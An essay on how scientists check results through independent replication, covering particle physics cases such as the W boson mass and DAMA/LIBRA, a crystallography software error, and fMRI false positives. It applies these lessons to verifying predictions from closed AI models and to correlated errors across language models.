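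A second detector can check a result only if it can make the same measurement. DØ reported an imbalance between pairs of positive muons and pairs of negative muons that disagreed with the Standard Model by 3.9 sigma. DØ could reverse its magnets to cancel false imbalances caused by the detector, but CDF had no equivalent method and could not check the result. Two very different instruments are less likely to share a fault, but they are also less likely to be able to check each other's results. Without confirmation, an unexpected result meets scepticism. Grannis gives the example of the dark matter signal claimed by the DAMA experiment.

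### How a shared fault defeats two detectors

Suppose each of two detectors has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a certain false signal. If their errors are independent, the chance that both produce it is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

Now suppose there is also a one in 10,000 chance of a fault in software both teams use that would produce the false signal in both detectors. The joint risk rises from 1 in a million to about 101 in a million (1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000). The shared fault makes a false confirmation about 100 times more likely, even though it is ten times less likely than a fault in either detector.

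A third detector that used the same software would reduce the risk only from 101 in a million to just over 100. Halving the chance of the software fault would reduce the risk to 51 in a million. When a shared fault accounts for most of the risk, the teams gain much more from finding it than from building another detector. A fault like this, which makes several supposedly separate checks fail in the same way, is called a *common-mode error*.

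Separate teams can also make the same mistakes. Junk and Lyons describe the search for the Θ⁺, a proposed five-quark particle. In 2003, four experiments reported evidence for it at four to five sigma, and six more did so over the next couple of years. Larger studies then found nothing, and physicists concluded that the Θ⁺ does not exist. Four independent flukes of that size would be extremely unlikely. Junk and Lyons suggest that the causes included poor estimates of the background and choosing events without blinding. The later teams also knew what mass the earlier ones had reported, so they knew where to look for a bump.

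### The 750 GeV excess

In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass of about 750 GeV, six times that of the Higgs. A new particle could have produced the extra pairs. Fowlie (2021), in *Comment on "Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results"*, reports that theorists wrote about 500 papers on the excess, although it never reached five sigma. The excess disappeared when the teams analysed more data about six months later.

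Two detectors can agree by chance even if they share no fault, because physicists search for new particles in many places. Suppose each team looks in 1,000 places, and chance produces a modest bump in any one of them 1% of the time. The chance that both teams see a bump in a given place is one in 10,000, but the chance of at least one shared bump across all 1,000 places is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. If both bumps must reach five sigma, that chance falls below one in ten billion.

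Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect and can correct for it when they know how many places they have searched. That number is hard to define. A student might count the masses tested in one search, while the head of a research group might count every search the group has run.

Fowlie argues that false alarms like this one waste time and damage physicists' credibility even when nobody formally claims a discovery, and that new ones attract attention every year. The criticism is reasonable as applied to how physicists reacted, though the detectors' teams followed their own rule and waited for more data. The second detector may have made the false alarm worse at first, since many theorists would probably have paid less attention to a weak signal from only one detector.

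### The mass of the W boson

The W boson carries the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. The Standard Model uses other measured quantities to predict the boson's mass to within about 6 MeV. A clear mismatch between the measured and predicted mass might be a sign of particles too heavy for any collider to produce. In 2022, the CDF team published a final analysis of its old Tevatron data and found such a mismatch.

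| Source | W mass in MeV |
|---|---|
| Standard Model prediction | 80,353 ± 6 |
| CDF (2022) | 80,433.5 ± 9.4 |
| ATLAS (2023, preliminary) | 80,360 ± 16 |
| CMS (2024) | 80,360.2 ± 9.9 |

*Masse des W-Bosons mit erhöhter Genauigkeit bestimmt* (2023) gives the ATLAS figure, which came from a new analysis of collisions that ATLAS recorded in 2011. The CMS figure comes from the CMS Collaboration's *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2026.

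The CDF and CMS values differ by 73.3 MeV. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty on the difference is √(9.4² + 9.9²), or 13.7 MeV, so the values disagree by about 5.4 sigma. At least one team has almost certainly made a mistake or underestimated its uncertainty.

The errors in the ATLAS and CMS measurements of the W boson's mass might not be independent, so their agreement is not enough to show that CDF's result is wrong. A W boson can decay into a muon and a neutrino, and the neutrino escapes undetected. Physicists therefore work out the W's mass mainly from the muon, using theoretical models of how the bosons were moving and how quarks and gluons move inside the proton. An error in either model could shift both LHC results in the same direction.

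CMS took several steps to guard against this:

- It estimated the motion of the W bosons from its own W data, where earlier measurements at proton colliders had adjusted their models using the related Z boson.
- It repeated the measurement with a method that makes fewer theoretical assumptions.
- It tested its method on the Z, which often decays into two visible muons. The team ignored one muon, as if it were a neutrino, and calculated the Z's mass from the other. The answer agreed with the known mass, which earlier experiments had measured to within 2 MeV.

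Before CMS published, Grannis and Montgomery also raised the possibility that physicists had been steering their results, perhaps unconsciously, towards earlier values, in which case CDF would have been the first to get the right answer. CMS guarded against this by adding a hidden random offset of up to 500 MeV in either direction to its result until it had settled its methods, so nobody on the team could have known whether a change to the analysis was moving the result towards the prediction.

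I think CDF is more likely to be wrong, because CMS matched its precision and passed a test with a known answer. CDF's earlier measurement also disagrees with its 2022 one, and the average of earlier experiments that CMS quotes leaves out the 2022 value. But nobody has shown what went wrong, and CDF cannot record new collisions because the Tevatron has closed.

### What CERN's open data allows

In 2020, CERN announced a policy of releasing LHC data to the public. With the data and the right software, outsiders can rerun parts of an analysis, look for mistakes and test theories that the original team never considered. Sometimes a team also publishes its likelihood function, a formula for how well each possible answer fits the data. This lets outsiders redo the final statistical step, but they must still trust everything that went into the formula.

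Open data allows reproduction but not replication, since any faults in the CMS detector also affect an outsider's reanalysis of its data. The data also leaves out most collisions. Roughly a billion happen each second inside each detector, which can store only about 1,000 of them. Automatic filters choose which to keep and permanently discard the rest. If a filter discarded the traces of a new particle, neither the team nor anyone else could find them later.

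Even the stored data is hard to use. Junk and Lyons explain that calibration takes so much work that teams usually do it once and share the results among themselves. Outsiders may forget a correction, a mistake that a colleague would have caught in internal review. Fowlie worries that people will search public data until they find an impressive fluke, and suggests requiring them to register their plans before they get access.

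### What would count as a second predictor?

Suppose a closed AI model predicts whether a new drug will damage the liver, and outsiders want a second model to check it. The second model would need separate data, a different design, a separate team and different incentives.

Data is probably the hardest of these to separate, and even the rebuilt versions of AlphaFold 3 shared much of their data. For the liver model, the second team could measure the toxicity of a different set of drugs. If it can't afford to, the two teams could split the existing measurements, but each model would then have less to learn from. The second model also must not train on the first one's predictions, because it could copy the mistakes in them.

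A simple calculation shows how much separate data might matter. Suppose two models answer yes or no, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong about 1.2% of the time. But if half of each model's errors come from faulty data that both used, their shared answers are wrong about 6% of the time. That is still better than one model alone, but about five times the error rate of two independent models. AI models built by different companies tend to make some of the same mistakes.

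Two models are less likely to learn the same error from the same data if their designs differ, as CMS's crystals differ from ATLAS's liquid argon. Separate teams help catch programming mistakes if they write their own code and don't compare answers too early. They could publish hashes of their predictions first and then reveal the files together, so nobody would have to rely on two leaders to keep a secret.

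The second team should also have something to gain from proving the first one wrong. DØ once published a rough measurement before CDF had finished a better one, and Grannis and Montgomery think the competition prompted CDF to publish. A model from Isomorphic Labs would be a poor check on one from Google DeepMind, because Demis Hassabis runs both companies. A competitor's model could also provide some evidence about whether the first has hidden aims. If the first model favoured drugs that its owner had patented, the competitor would have no reason to want its own model to do the same.

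#### Cost and security

A fully separate predictor could cost about as much as the first, or more if its team has to collect new measurements. Even particle physicists struggle to pay for a second detector. Grannis and Montgomery report that planners of the Electron Ion Collider, a new American machine, postponed theirs because the expected funding would barely cover one.

Competition sometimes provides a second model anyway, as it has with OpenAI and Anthropic in mathematics. Outsiders would still need both companies to run their models on the same questions and publish the answers. When a laboratory can test predictions cheaply, a few hundred experiments would probably be a better use of the money than a second model. A second model is more useful when the experiment would be slow, dangerous or impossible.

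If the developer closed the first model to prevent misuse, a second one also adds a security risk. A thief could misuse either model alone, even though scientists want both to agree before they trust an answer. Suppose each model has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the other. The chance that at least one is stolen is then 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%, nearly double the risk with one model. ATLAS and CMS didn't have this problem, because a second detector doesn't give anyone a dangerous tool.

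The second model may not need all the abilities of the first. If the first can design new molecules, the second could be limited to estimating whether a given molecule is toxic. It could still check some of the first model's most important claims, and it would be less useful to a thief.

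## DAMA/LIBRA: a claim the field could not reproduce

Physicists have not accepted that the DAMA/LIBRA experiment detected dark matter, although its signal is statistically much stronger than the Higgs boson signal was in 2012. They accepted the Higgs soon after two experiments, ATLAS and CMS, both found it.

Dark matter is an unknown substance that makes up about 27% of the mass and energy in the universe. Astronomers infer its existence from its gravity. Many physicists think it consists of particles that usually pass through ordinary matter but occasionally hit an atomic nucleus.

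DAMA's physicists looked for these collisions with sodium iodide crystals under 1,400 metres of rock at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. A particle that hits a crystal produces a flash of light, which sensors record. Most flashes come from traces of radioactivity, so the team looked for a yearly pattern. The Sun carries the solar system through the galaxy's dark matter at roughly 240 km/s. Part of the Earth's 30 km/s orbital motion adds to this speed in June and subtracts from it in December, so the crystals should record slightly more collisions in June.

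The team reported a hint of this pattern in 1997, using about 100 kg of crystals. A larger version with about 250 kg, DAMA/LIBRA, ran from 2003 to 2024 and saw the same pattern. For flashes with energies of 2 to 6 keV, the rate goes above and below its average by 10.2 counts per day, per tonne of crystal, per keV. Across the whole detector, that is about ten more flashes a day than average in early June and ten fewer in early December.

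The pattern resembles the signal expected from dark matter in two other ways. It disappears above 6 keV and appears only when a single crystal flashes. A dark matter particle should almost never hit two crystals, but radioactivity can easily set off several.

### Why 13.7 sigma was not enough

Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa (2026) put the pattern's significance at 13.7 sigma in *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors*. Chance alone would produce a result that strong less than once in 10⁴⁰ tries. All three researchers belong to competing experiments, but they call the pattern unequivocal. *An independent search for annual modulation and its significance in ANAIS-112 data* (2019) also found decisive evidence for it with four statistical tests.

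However, a high sigma rules out only chance as an explanation. Many other things change with the seasons, including temperature, radon levels and the number of muons that reach underground laboratories from the atmosphere.

Suppose a physicist who has seen no data gives a 1% chance that dark matter causes a yearly pattern of this size in the crystals, and a 5% chance that some overlooked seasonal effect does. After seeing the pattern, the physicist should still think a seasonal effect is five times as likely as dark matter. Ten more years of the same data would raise the sigma without changing those odds. The June peak and the other features can change them. If only one in ten such seasonal effects would imitate all of these features, dark matter becomes twice as likely as a seasonal effect. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why physicists wanted a different kind of evidence.

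DAMA's team looked for ordinary causes. In its first experiment, it estimated that radon, temperature, electronic noise, neutrons and muons each had an effect at least 100 times too small to explain the signal. Outsiders have suggested other causes, such as helium leaking into the light sensors, but Martinez and colleagues consider all of them unlikely or impossible.

The analysis itself may also have produced the signal. The team divided its record into sets of about a year and subtracted each set's average rate. If the background rose steadily and each set started in September, the rate would be below average every autumn and above average every summer, then drop when the next set began. A smooth wave fitted to this sawtooth would peak three quarters of the way through each set, in early June. A steady rise of about 32 counts per day, per tonne, per keV each year would produce a wave as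 large as DAMA's.

Physicists on COSINE-100, a competing experiment, analysed their own data this way and got a false pattern about as large as DAMA's, but with the opposite timing. Their background was falling, as expected from radioactive decay. DAMA's team replied that its own background would have had to keep rising to produce its pattern this way, and Martinez and colleagues agree that this is hard to explain physically.

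Outsiders can't settle the question by repeating the analysis, because DAMA's team has not released its data. With the data, they could check how the team selected flashes, calibrated their energies and handled slow changes in the background.

### The trouble with comparing different materials

Other detectors found nothing, including those filled with liquid xenon, which are more than ten million times as sensitive as DAMA to WIMPs (weakly interacting massive particles), long the favourite candidate for dark matter. *Hunting dark matter* (Kahlhoefer, von Krosigk and colleagues, 2026) concludes that DAMA's signal conflicts with many other experiments under the most common assumptions about how dark matter interacts with ordinary matter.

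DAMA's supporters could question those assumptions, because dark matter might affect sodium but not xenon. Antipov describes one such proposal, which physicists at Southern Federal University in Russia published with DAMA's leader, Rita Bernabei. They suggest that dark matter consists of "dark atoms", in which a heavy charged particle is bound to a helium nucleus. Sodium nuclei could capture these atoms and release a gamma ray in the energy range where DAMA sees its pattern, but heavier nuclei such as xenon could not.

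Experimenters could test some of the alternatives separately. For example, the Korean experiment KIMS used caesium iodide to check whether DAMA's signal came from iodine, and ruled this out for WIMPs more than about 20 times as heavy as a proton. But only another sodium iodide experiment could test the claim without assuming much about dark matter.

### ANAIS-112 and COSINE-100

Building a comparable detector took a long time, partly because few groups could make crystals as pure as DAMA's. DM-Ice17, an early attempt, had 17 kg of sodium iodide deep in the Antarctic ice, but the detector was too small and its background too high. COSINE-100 ran in South Korea from October 2016 to March 2023, and ANAIS-112 ran in Spain from August 2017 to January 2026. Their crystals were less pure than DAMA's but good enough to detect a signal of the size DAMA reported.

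The table gives the size of the yearly rise and fall in each experiment, in counts per day per tonne per keV. Exposure is the mass of the crystals multiplied by the time the experiment ran.

| Experiment | Exposure (kg-years) | 1–6 keV | 2–6 keV | Conflict with DAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMA | 1,126 (1–6 keV); 2,462 (2–6 keV) | 10.5 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 0.8 | |
| ANAIS-112, first six years | 626 | −0.4 ± 2.5 | 1.1 ± 2.5 | 4.0 and 3.5 sigma |
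| COSINE-100, all data | 358 | 1.7 ± 2.9 | 5.3 ± 3.1 | 3.6 sigma at 1–3 keV |
| Both combined | 984 | 0.5 ± 1.9 | 2.7 ± 2.1 | 4.7 and 3.5 sigma |

The ANAIS figures come from *Towards a robust model-independent test of the DAMA/LIBRA dark matter signal* (Amaré, Apilluelo and colleagues, 2025), and the COSINE figures come from *COSINE-100 Full Dataset Challenges the Annual Modulation Signal of DAMA/LIBRA* (Carlin, Cho and colleagues, 2024). The two teams then published the combined result in *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112* (2025).

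COSINE-100 alone would not have settled the matter. Between 2 and 6 keV, its result is 1.7 sigma from zero and about 1.5 sigma from DAMA's, so it is reasonably consistent with both values. Its stronger evidence comes from 1 to 3 keV, where DAMA's pattern is largest. ANAIS-112 found no sign of the pattern in any range. When ANAIS-112 stopped, it had enough data for a test at about five sigma.

The COSINE team used a form of blind analysis. It developed its methods on at most the first three years of data, without looking at when the relevant flashes had occurred. It examined the timing of the full data only after testing the methods on simulations. Both teams also share their processed data. *Search for Annual Modulation in Combined ANAIS 112 and COSINE 100 Data* (2025) applies another statistical method to the combined results.

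The two experiments are less independent than ATLAS and CMS, because the same company, Alpha Spectra, grew the crystals for both from similar powder. A fault in those crystals could in principle hide a real signal from both teams. Suppose there is a 1% chance that both would miss real dark matter for such a reason, and that both would certainly see nothing if the cause were specific to DAMA. The physicist who thought dark matter was twice as likely as a seasonal effect should now think it is 50 times less likely than a seasonal effect.

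### DAMA's reply: the crystals may respond differently

DAMA's team argues that these comparisons do not fully account for how its crystals respond to dark matter. When a particle hits a nucleus, the recoiling nucleus produces less light than an electron with the same energy would. The *quenching factor* is the ratio of the nucleus's light to the electron's. DAMA's team reported a factor of 0.30 for sodium in 1996. The ANAIS team found about 0.21 for crystals like its own, and the COSINE team found about 0.13 at a recoil energy of 10 keV.

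If all these figures are right, a sodium nucleus recoiling with 10 keV produces a flash that registers as 3 keV in DAMA, 2.1 keV in ANAIS-112 and 1.3 keV in COSINE-100. Physicists who compare the same range of flash energies in each detector would then be comparing recoils of different energies.

Both teams repeated their analyses to allow for this. DAMA's range of 2 to 6 keV corresponds to about 1.3 to 4.0 keV in ANAIS-112 and 0.9 to 3.1 keV in COSINE-100. In these ranges, ANAIS-112 disagrees with DAMA at 4.2 sigma and COSINE-100 at about 3.2 sigma. When the COSINE team assumed that dark matter hits iodine instead of sodium, the disagreement fell to 2.8 sigma.

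DAMA's objection is reasonable, but it seems to explain little of the disagreement. It also doesn't help the dark atom theory much, because dark atoms would release gamma rays, which deposit their energy through electrons, and the quenching factor for nuclei would not matter. The theory's supporters would need another reason why sodium in Spain and South Korea did not capture dark atoms, perhaps the different depths of the laboratories.

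Outsiders may soon be able to check the crystals. INFN, Italy's national institute for nuclear physics, now holds them, and Martinez and colleagues want physicists to measure their purity, quenching factor and stability. The planned SABRE experiment would put sodium iodide detectors at Gran Sasso and in Australia. A dark matter signal should peak in June at both sites, while a weather effect should follow the local seasons.

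Finding dark matter would not settle the dispute. Michelman (2026) reported in *The Search for a Top Dark Matter Candidate Was Losing Hope* that scientists at Gran Sasso were working to confirm a potential detection from September 2026. Even if they succeed, they will still need to explain why DAMA saw a yearly pattern when the other sodium iodide detectors did not.

### The experimenter's regress

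If dark matter causes DAMA's pattern, then ANAIS-112 and COSINE-100 are poor detectors, because they did not detect it. If it doesn't, they may be working perfectly, and something is wrong with DAMA's experiment or its interpretation. To know which detectors are good, physicists would need to know whether the signal is real, which is what they built the detectors to find out.

The sociologist Harry Collins called this circle the *experimenter's regress* in *Changing Order* (1985). He had studied a dispute over Joseph Weber, an American physicist who claimed around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves with large aluminium cylinders. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing, but Weber's supporters and critics could each blame the other side's equipment. Collins argued that experiments alone could not end the dispute and scientists also relied on things like reputation and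 persuasion.

The standard reply, which the philosopher Allan Franklin developed in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994), is that scientists can calibrate an instrument on a signal they already understand. Weber's critics, for example, sent artificial pulses of energy into the detectors and compared how well different methods picked them up.

The ANAIS team calibrated its detectors in a similar way. Its crystals contain traces of radioactive sodium-22, which produces flashes of 0.9 keV. The rate of these flashes fell over six years with a lifetime of 1,389 ± 51 days, which matches the known value of 1,369 days. So the detector can track slow changes in flashes even fainter than the ones in dispute. The team also simulated its experiment 20,000 times with DAMA's pattern added, and on average its analysis recovered the correct size of the pattern. To have much chance of hiding the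 pattern, the share of flashes the detector detects would have to fluctuate by about 5%, and the measured variation was about 0.3%.

Collins answered that calibration assumes the known signal resembles the unknown one closely enough, which people can also dispute. In DAMA's case, the dispute is about the quenching factor. Sodium-22 tests how a crystal responds to electrons, but dark matter might hit nuclei. Physicists have no known source of dark matter to test with, so they use neutrons, which also hit nuclei, as a closer substitute, but different teams get different results.

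Calibration therefore makes the disagreement much narrower, though it doesn't eliminate the regress. Instead of just saying that the other detectors are bad, a defender of DAMA now has to explain how detectors that measure faint flashes correctly could miss this particular signal, and physicists can test that explanation.

### Relying on results that you cannot check

Most scientists never calibrate a dark matter detector, so they have to take someone else's word for what it found. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that this kind of trust can be rational. His example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done all the work alone, and many would not have known how their colleagues reached a particular number. If people could know only what they had checked themselves, none of the 99 would know that their own paper was right.

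Hardwig argues that if you have good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a belief, you have good reason to share it, even without seeing the expert's evidence. Checking for yourself may make you less reliable if you know less about the subject.

Physicists believe that the yearly pattern DAMA reported exists, even though they have not seen the raw data. Secrecy therefore can't be the whole reason they rejected the dark matter claim.

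Hardwig's argument does not require anyone to accept DAMA's claim. The team had excellent evidence for the pattern but weaker evidence for its cause, since people who know a detector well can still overlook a seasonal effect. Experts on similar detectors also disagreed with the team, so an outsider cannot defer to both sides.

### Believing, using and building on a result

Scientists can respond to a result in at least three ways, which need different amounts of evidence.

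Somebody who doubts a result can still sensibly use it to guide a decision. The ANAIS and COSINE teams used DAMA's claim to choose their material, their energy range and the date of the peak they looked for. Similarly, a chemist might test a molecule that a closed model gives a 20% chance of working as a drug, while believing that it will probably fail.

Building on a result means treating it as established in further work. For example, physicists could have taken the particle masses that fit DAMA's signal as known and designed every new detector for them, but they did not. A search limited to those masses would have missed any other kind of dark matter.

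Building on a result needs stronger evidence than using it once, because errors accumulate. If a conclusion depends on five independent results, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Building on a result can also require understanding it. A mathematician may believe a theorem of OpenAI's that Lean has checked, but struggle to build on it if nobody understands the proof.

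### Would a unique predictor face the same problems?

The lack of confirmation seems to have mattered most in DAMA's case. If ANAIS-112 and COSINE-100 had both found the June peak, many physicists would probably have taken the dark matter claim seriously even without DAMA's raw data. If DAMA had released its data but the other two had still found nothing, outsiders might have found the cause of the pattern sooner, but they would have had hardly any more reason to think dark matter was responsible.

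If a closed AI model could make predictions that no other model could, no second model could confirm or contradict them. Scientists would have less reason to reject its claims than they had to reject DAMA's, but they would also lack the kind of evidence that persuaded them that the Higgs boson exists.

Two of DAMA's other problems would remain. Outsiders would not have the model's weights or training data, and they would have to consider ordinary explanations for its success, such as test answers in the training data or failures the developer did not publish. Hardwig's argument would also be harder to apply, because outsiders would have to trust both the model's answers and the developer's account of the model.

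The model would have one large advantage over DAMA, which made a single major claim and had no known dark matter to test its detector on. Outsiders could ask the model thousands of questions whose answers they already know or can soon measure. Franklin had this kind of calibration in mind, and a good record would justify believing many of the model's other answers to similar questions.

Collins's objection applies again when the new question differs from those the model has already answered well. If a model with an excellent record on protein structures predicted the mass of a dark matter particle, physicists could learn little from that record about whether the prediction was right, just as they learn little from sodium-22 about how a crystal responds to a recoiling nucleus. They could still use the prediction to decide where to look first, but they should not base other work on it until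 a detector finds the particle.

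## Shared software errors in crystallography and brain imaging: when many papers rest on one tool

A fault in one widely used tool can mislead every scientist who relies on it, just as a fault in shared software could mislead both ATLAS and CMS. This has already happened with ordinary software. An error in one laboratory's private program led to five papers with wrong protein structures. In brain imaging, researchers around the world used statistical methods that too often showed activity where there was none, even though anyone could inspect some of the software.

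### Geoffrey Chang's five papers

Geoffrey Chang of the Scripps Research Institute in California worked out the structures of proteins in cell membranes. The best known was MsbA, which carries fat molecules, according to *Further retractions of papers published in the journal Science* (2006). Such proteins are very hard to crystallise, and Chang's results appeared in leading journals from 2001.

Crystallographers fire X-rays at a crystal and measure the brightness of the spots made by the scattered rays. Many of the spots come in pairs, and heavy atoms in the crystal can make one spot slightly brighter than the other. The direction of this difference helps to tell the true structure from its mirror image. Chang's group processed its measurements with a homemade program that swapped the two columns of data for these pairs. This reversed every difference, so the group fitted its proteins to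 a mirror image of the correct map. The data was too coarse to make the mistake obvious.

In September 2006, a Swiss team led by Kaspar Locher published the structure of a related protein in *Nature*. One of its coils was flipped by 180 degrees compared with Chang's structure, according to the blog post *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions*. Chang traced the disagreement to his program. That December, he retracted three papers in *Science* and reported that two in other journals also contained wrong structures, according to *A Scientist's Nightmare* (2006). He told Gawrylewski, a reporter for *The Scientist*, that ten lines of code were to blame and that he had considered the program's output as trustworthy as a social security number.

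The five papers described the protein MsbA from three kinds of bacteria and a second protein, EmrE. The same program had processed the data for all of them, so another paper from the group could not expose the fault. A reader could still reasonably have thought that the later structures supported the first.

The structures also hindered scientists whose evidence conflicted with them. David Clarke, a biochemist at the University of Toronto, told *Science* that his team had struggled to persuade journals to accept experiments that contradicted Chang's MsbA structure.

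Other crystallographers could not inspect the program, which may have delayed the discovery. Locher exposed the error without seeing the program, using his own crystals and measurements. A second team might expose errors in a closed AI model the same way.

### False activity in brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood as a sign of brain activity. A scan divides the brain into roughly 100,000 small blocks called voxels. Testing them all brings in the look-elsewhere effect: with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each, about 1,000 would seem active by chance. Most researchers therefore look for clusters of active voxels:

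1. They keep the voxels that pass a first threshold, such as p = 0.01 or the stricter p = 0.001.
2. They group neighbouring voxels into clusters.
3. They report a cluster only if it is larger than chance would usually produce anywhere in the brain.

Researchers normally set the third step so that only 5% of analyses would report any false cluster. The software therefore has to calculate how large clusters get by chance. The standard calculation assumed that the similarity between the noise in two voxels falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve, and that the noise is equally smooth throughout the brain. In real scans, the noise in distant voxels is more alike than the curve implies, so chance produces larger clusters than the software calculates.

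Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested this on scans of 499 healthy people who had done no task in the scanner. The researchers invented a task timetable, for example ten seconds of activity followed by ten of rest. Across 3 million analyses, they drew groups of people at random and used the three most common software packages (SPM, FSL and AFNI) to look for brain regions that responded to the imaginary task, or responded differently in two groups. Since nobody had done the task, they counted any cluster the software reported as a false positive.

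With the looser threshold of p = 0.01, most tests gave false positives in 20% to 40% of analyses instead of 5%, and the worst gave them in 70%. With p = 0.001, the usual range was 5% to 15%. In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, an earlier version of the work, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) tested an informal rule that many researchers used, which was to apply p = 0.001 and then accept any cluster of ten or more voxels. Under this rule, 50% to 90% of analyses contained a false cluster with nearly all the software.

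The team also tried a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to see how large clusters get without a real effect. Its false-positive rate was about 5% in comparisons between two groups, but up to 40% in some tests of a single group. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, traced much of this excess to signals from large veins and other artefacts. Cleaning the data and testing for both increases and decreases in activity lowered the rate to about 5%.

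### From 40,000 papers to 3,500

The 2016 paper originally said that its results called some 40,000 fMRI studies into question. Neuroskeptic (2016), in *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream*, collected headlines about a software bug that could invalidate 15 years of brain research. But 40,000 was an estimate of the whole fMRI literature. Thomas Nichols, one of the three researchers, said he regretted the number and worked out a better one in NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016):

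- About 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data.
- Of those, 59% corrected for testing many voxels at once.
- Of those, 79% used clusters.
- Of those, 24% used a threshold of p = 0.01 or looser.

Multiplying these figures gives about 3,600 papers, which Nichols rounded to 3,500. Another 13,000 or so had made a more basic mistake by not correcting for multiple comparisons. The journal at first refused to print a correction because it would change the interpretation and not the facts, but later agreed. In 2018, the team estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 studies had used the worst setting.

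Not all of those 3,500 papers are wrong. If a study found a large effect, a better method would probably still find it. The share of published findings that are false depends on how many of the effects researchers looked for were real, so a false positive rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of published findings are false.

#### The replies

In 2017, Brown and Behrmann's *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data* introduced an exchange of letters about the study. In one letter, Robert Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, objected to the emphasis on the 70% figure, which came from one set of Finnish scans analysed in FSL with one combination of settings. Eklund and his co-authors agreed that choosing the highest rate had given too pessimistic a view.

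In another letter, Daniel Kessler and colleagues asked which published clusters readers could still trust. In the data they checked, nearly all clusters found with p = 0.001 passed a separate test. Those found with p = 0.01 passed reliably only if the software had given the whole cluster a p-value below 0.00001. Eklund's team replied that this cut-off might not carry over to other scanners and settings.

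Some critics also doubted whether a resting brain was a fair test. People still think while resting, and if everyone's thoughts happened to follow the imaginary timetable, the clusters might reflect real activity. The team responded in 2018 by giving each person a different random timetable, and the false positive rates did not fall.

Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston argued in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the method fails only with a loose first threshold, and that this was well known. They work on SPM, whose default is p = 0.001, but FSL's default was p = 0.01. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* later covered 388 studies and found that most FSL users still kept that setting. Among the 270 studies that used clusters, 121 used a threshold looser than 0.001 and 21 did not report theirs. So the fault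 may have been well known to specialists, but many users either did not know about it or ignored it.

### What open code did and did not do

While investigating AFNI's results, Eklund and colleagues found a 15-year-old bug in one of its programs. They said they could never have found it if AFNI's code had been closed. The bug got most of the headlines, but fixing it reduced the false positive rate only from 31.0% to 27.1% in one of the team's examples.

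The larger fault was the assumption about how noise spreads through the brain. Developers had published this assumption, so anyone could have questioned it without reading the code. But testing it required hundreds of real scans of people who weren't performing a task, and scanning is expensive, so researchers had mostly tested the software on simulated data. Testing on real scans became practical when laboratories around the world began sharing them.

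Open data did more than open code to expose the main fault. Eklund and colleagues measured the false positive rates by running each package on scans where they already knew the answer. They could have done the same with a closed program if they were allowed to use it. They did need the code to find the bug. Cox's team used Eklund and colleagues' published scripts and the same scans to check the results and improve AFNI.

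Open code did not ensure that anyone checked it. Users may even have had a reason not to, according to a post on Stanford's reproducibility website. Its writer had noticed more and more papers that used FSL or SPM for most of the analysis but AFNI's program for the final correction. The bug made that program too lenient, so more results looked significant. If scientists choose tools that give them publishable results, a fault that produces such results can help a tool spread.

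Open code was also not enough to correct the old papers. Most teams had not shared their scans or full statistical maps, so nobody else could rerun their analyses with a better method.

### How many independent results?

Suppose n studies estimate the same quantity, each with an error variance of σ², and any two of their errors have a correlation of r. To find the variance of their average, add up the variance of each error and the covariance of each pair, then divide by n². There are n variances of σ², and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ² if each pair counts once in each order. The result is

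σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If m studies were fully independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the *effective number* of independent studies:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the errors of 100 studies correlate at 0.3, the studies together provide as much evidence as 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3, independent studies.

| Correlation between errors | 10 studies | 100 studies | 1,000 studies |
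|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

As the number of studies grows, the effective number approaches a limit of 1/r. Averaging the studies cancels their individual errors but not the error they share, so a third detector with the same software would add little to ATLAS and CMS.

Ignoring the correlation makes a result look far too certain. If each of the 100 studies has a standard error of 10 units, a reviewer who assumes they are independent will report a margin of error of about 2 units for the average, when the correct margin is about 11.

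The formula assumes that every study is equally precise and every pair is equally correlated, which is rarely true. It also applies only to studies of the same quantity. A brain scan study of pain and one of memory can both use the same faulty threshold, but it would make no sense to average their results. Estimating r is the hardest part, because papers seldom give enough detail to show how much of their error they share.

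### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Scientists could check one AI model by asking several others if the models made independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether errors are independent using multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten answers per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

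Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on more wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even after the researchers allowed for company and design. Better models from different companies may therefore be less useful as checks on one another than they seem.

Outsiders cannot always see when AI models depend on each other. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers who compared them knew of no public connection between the two.

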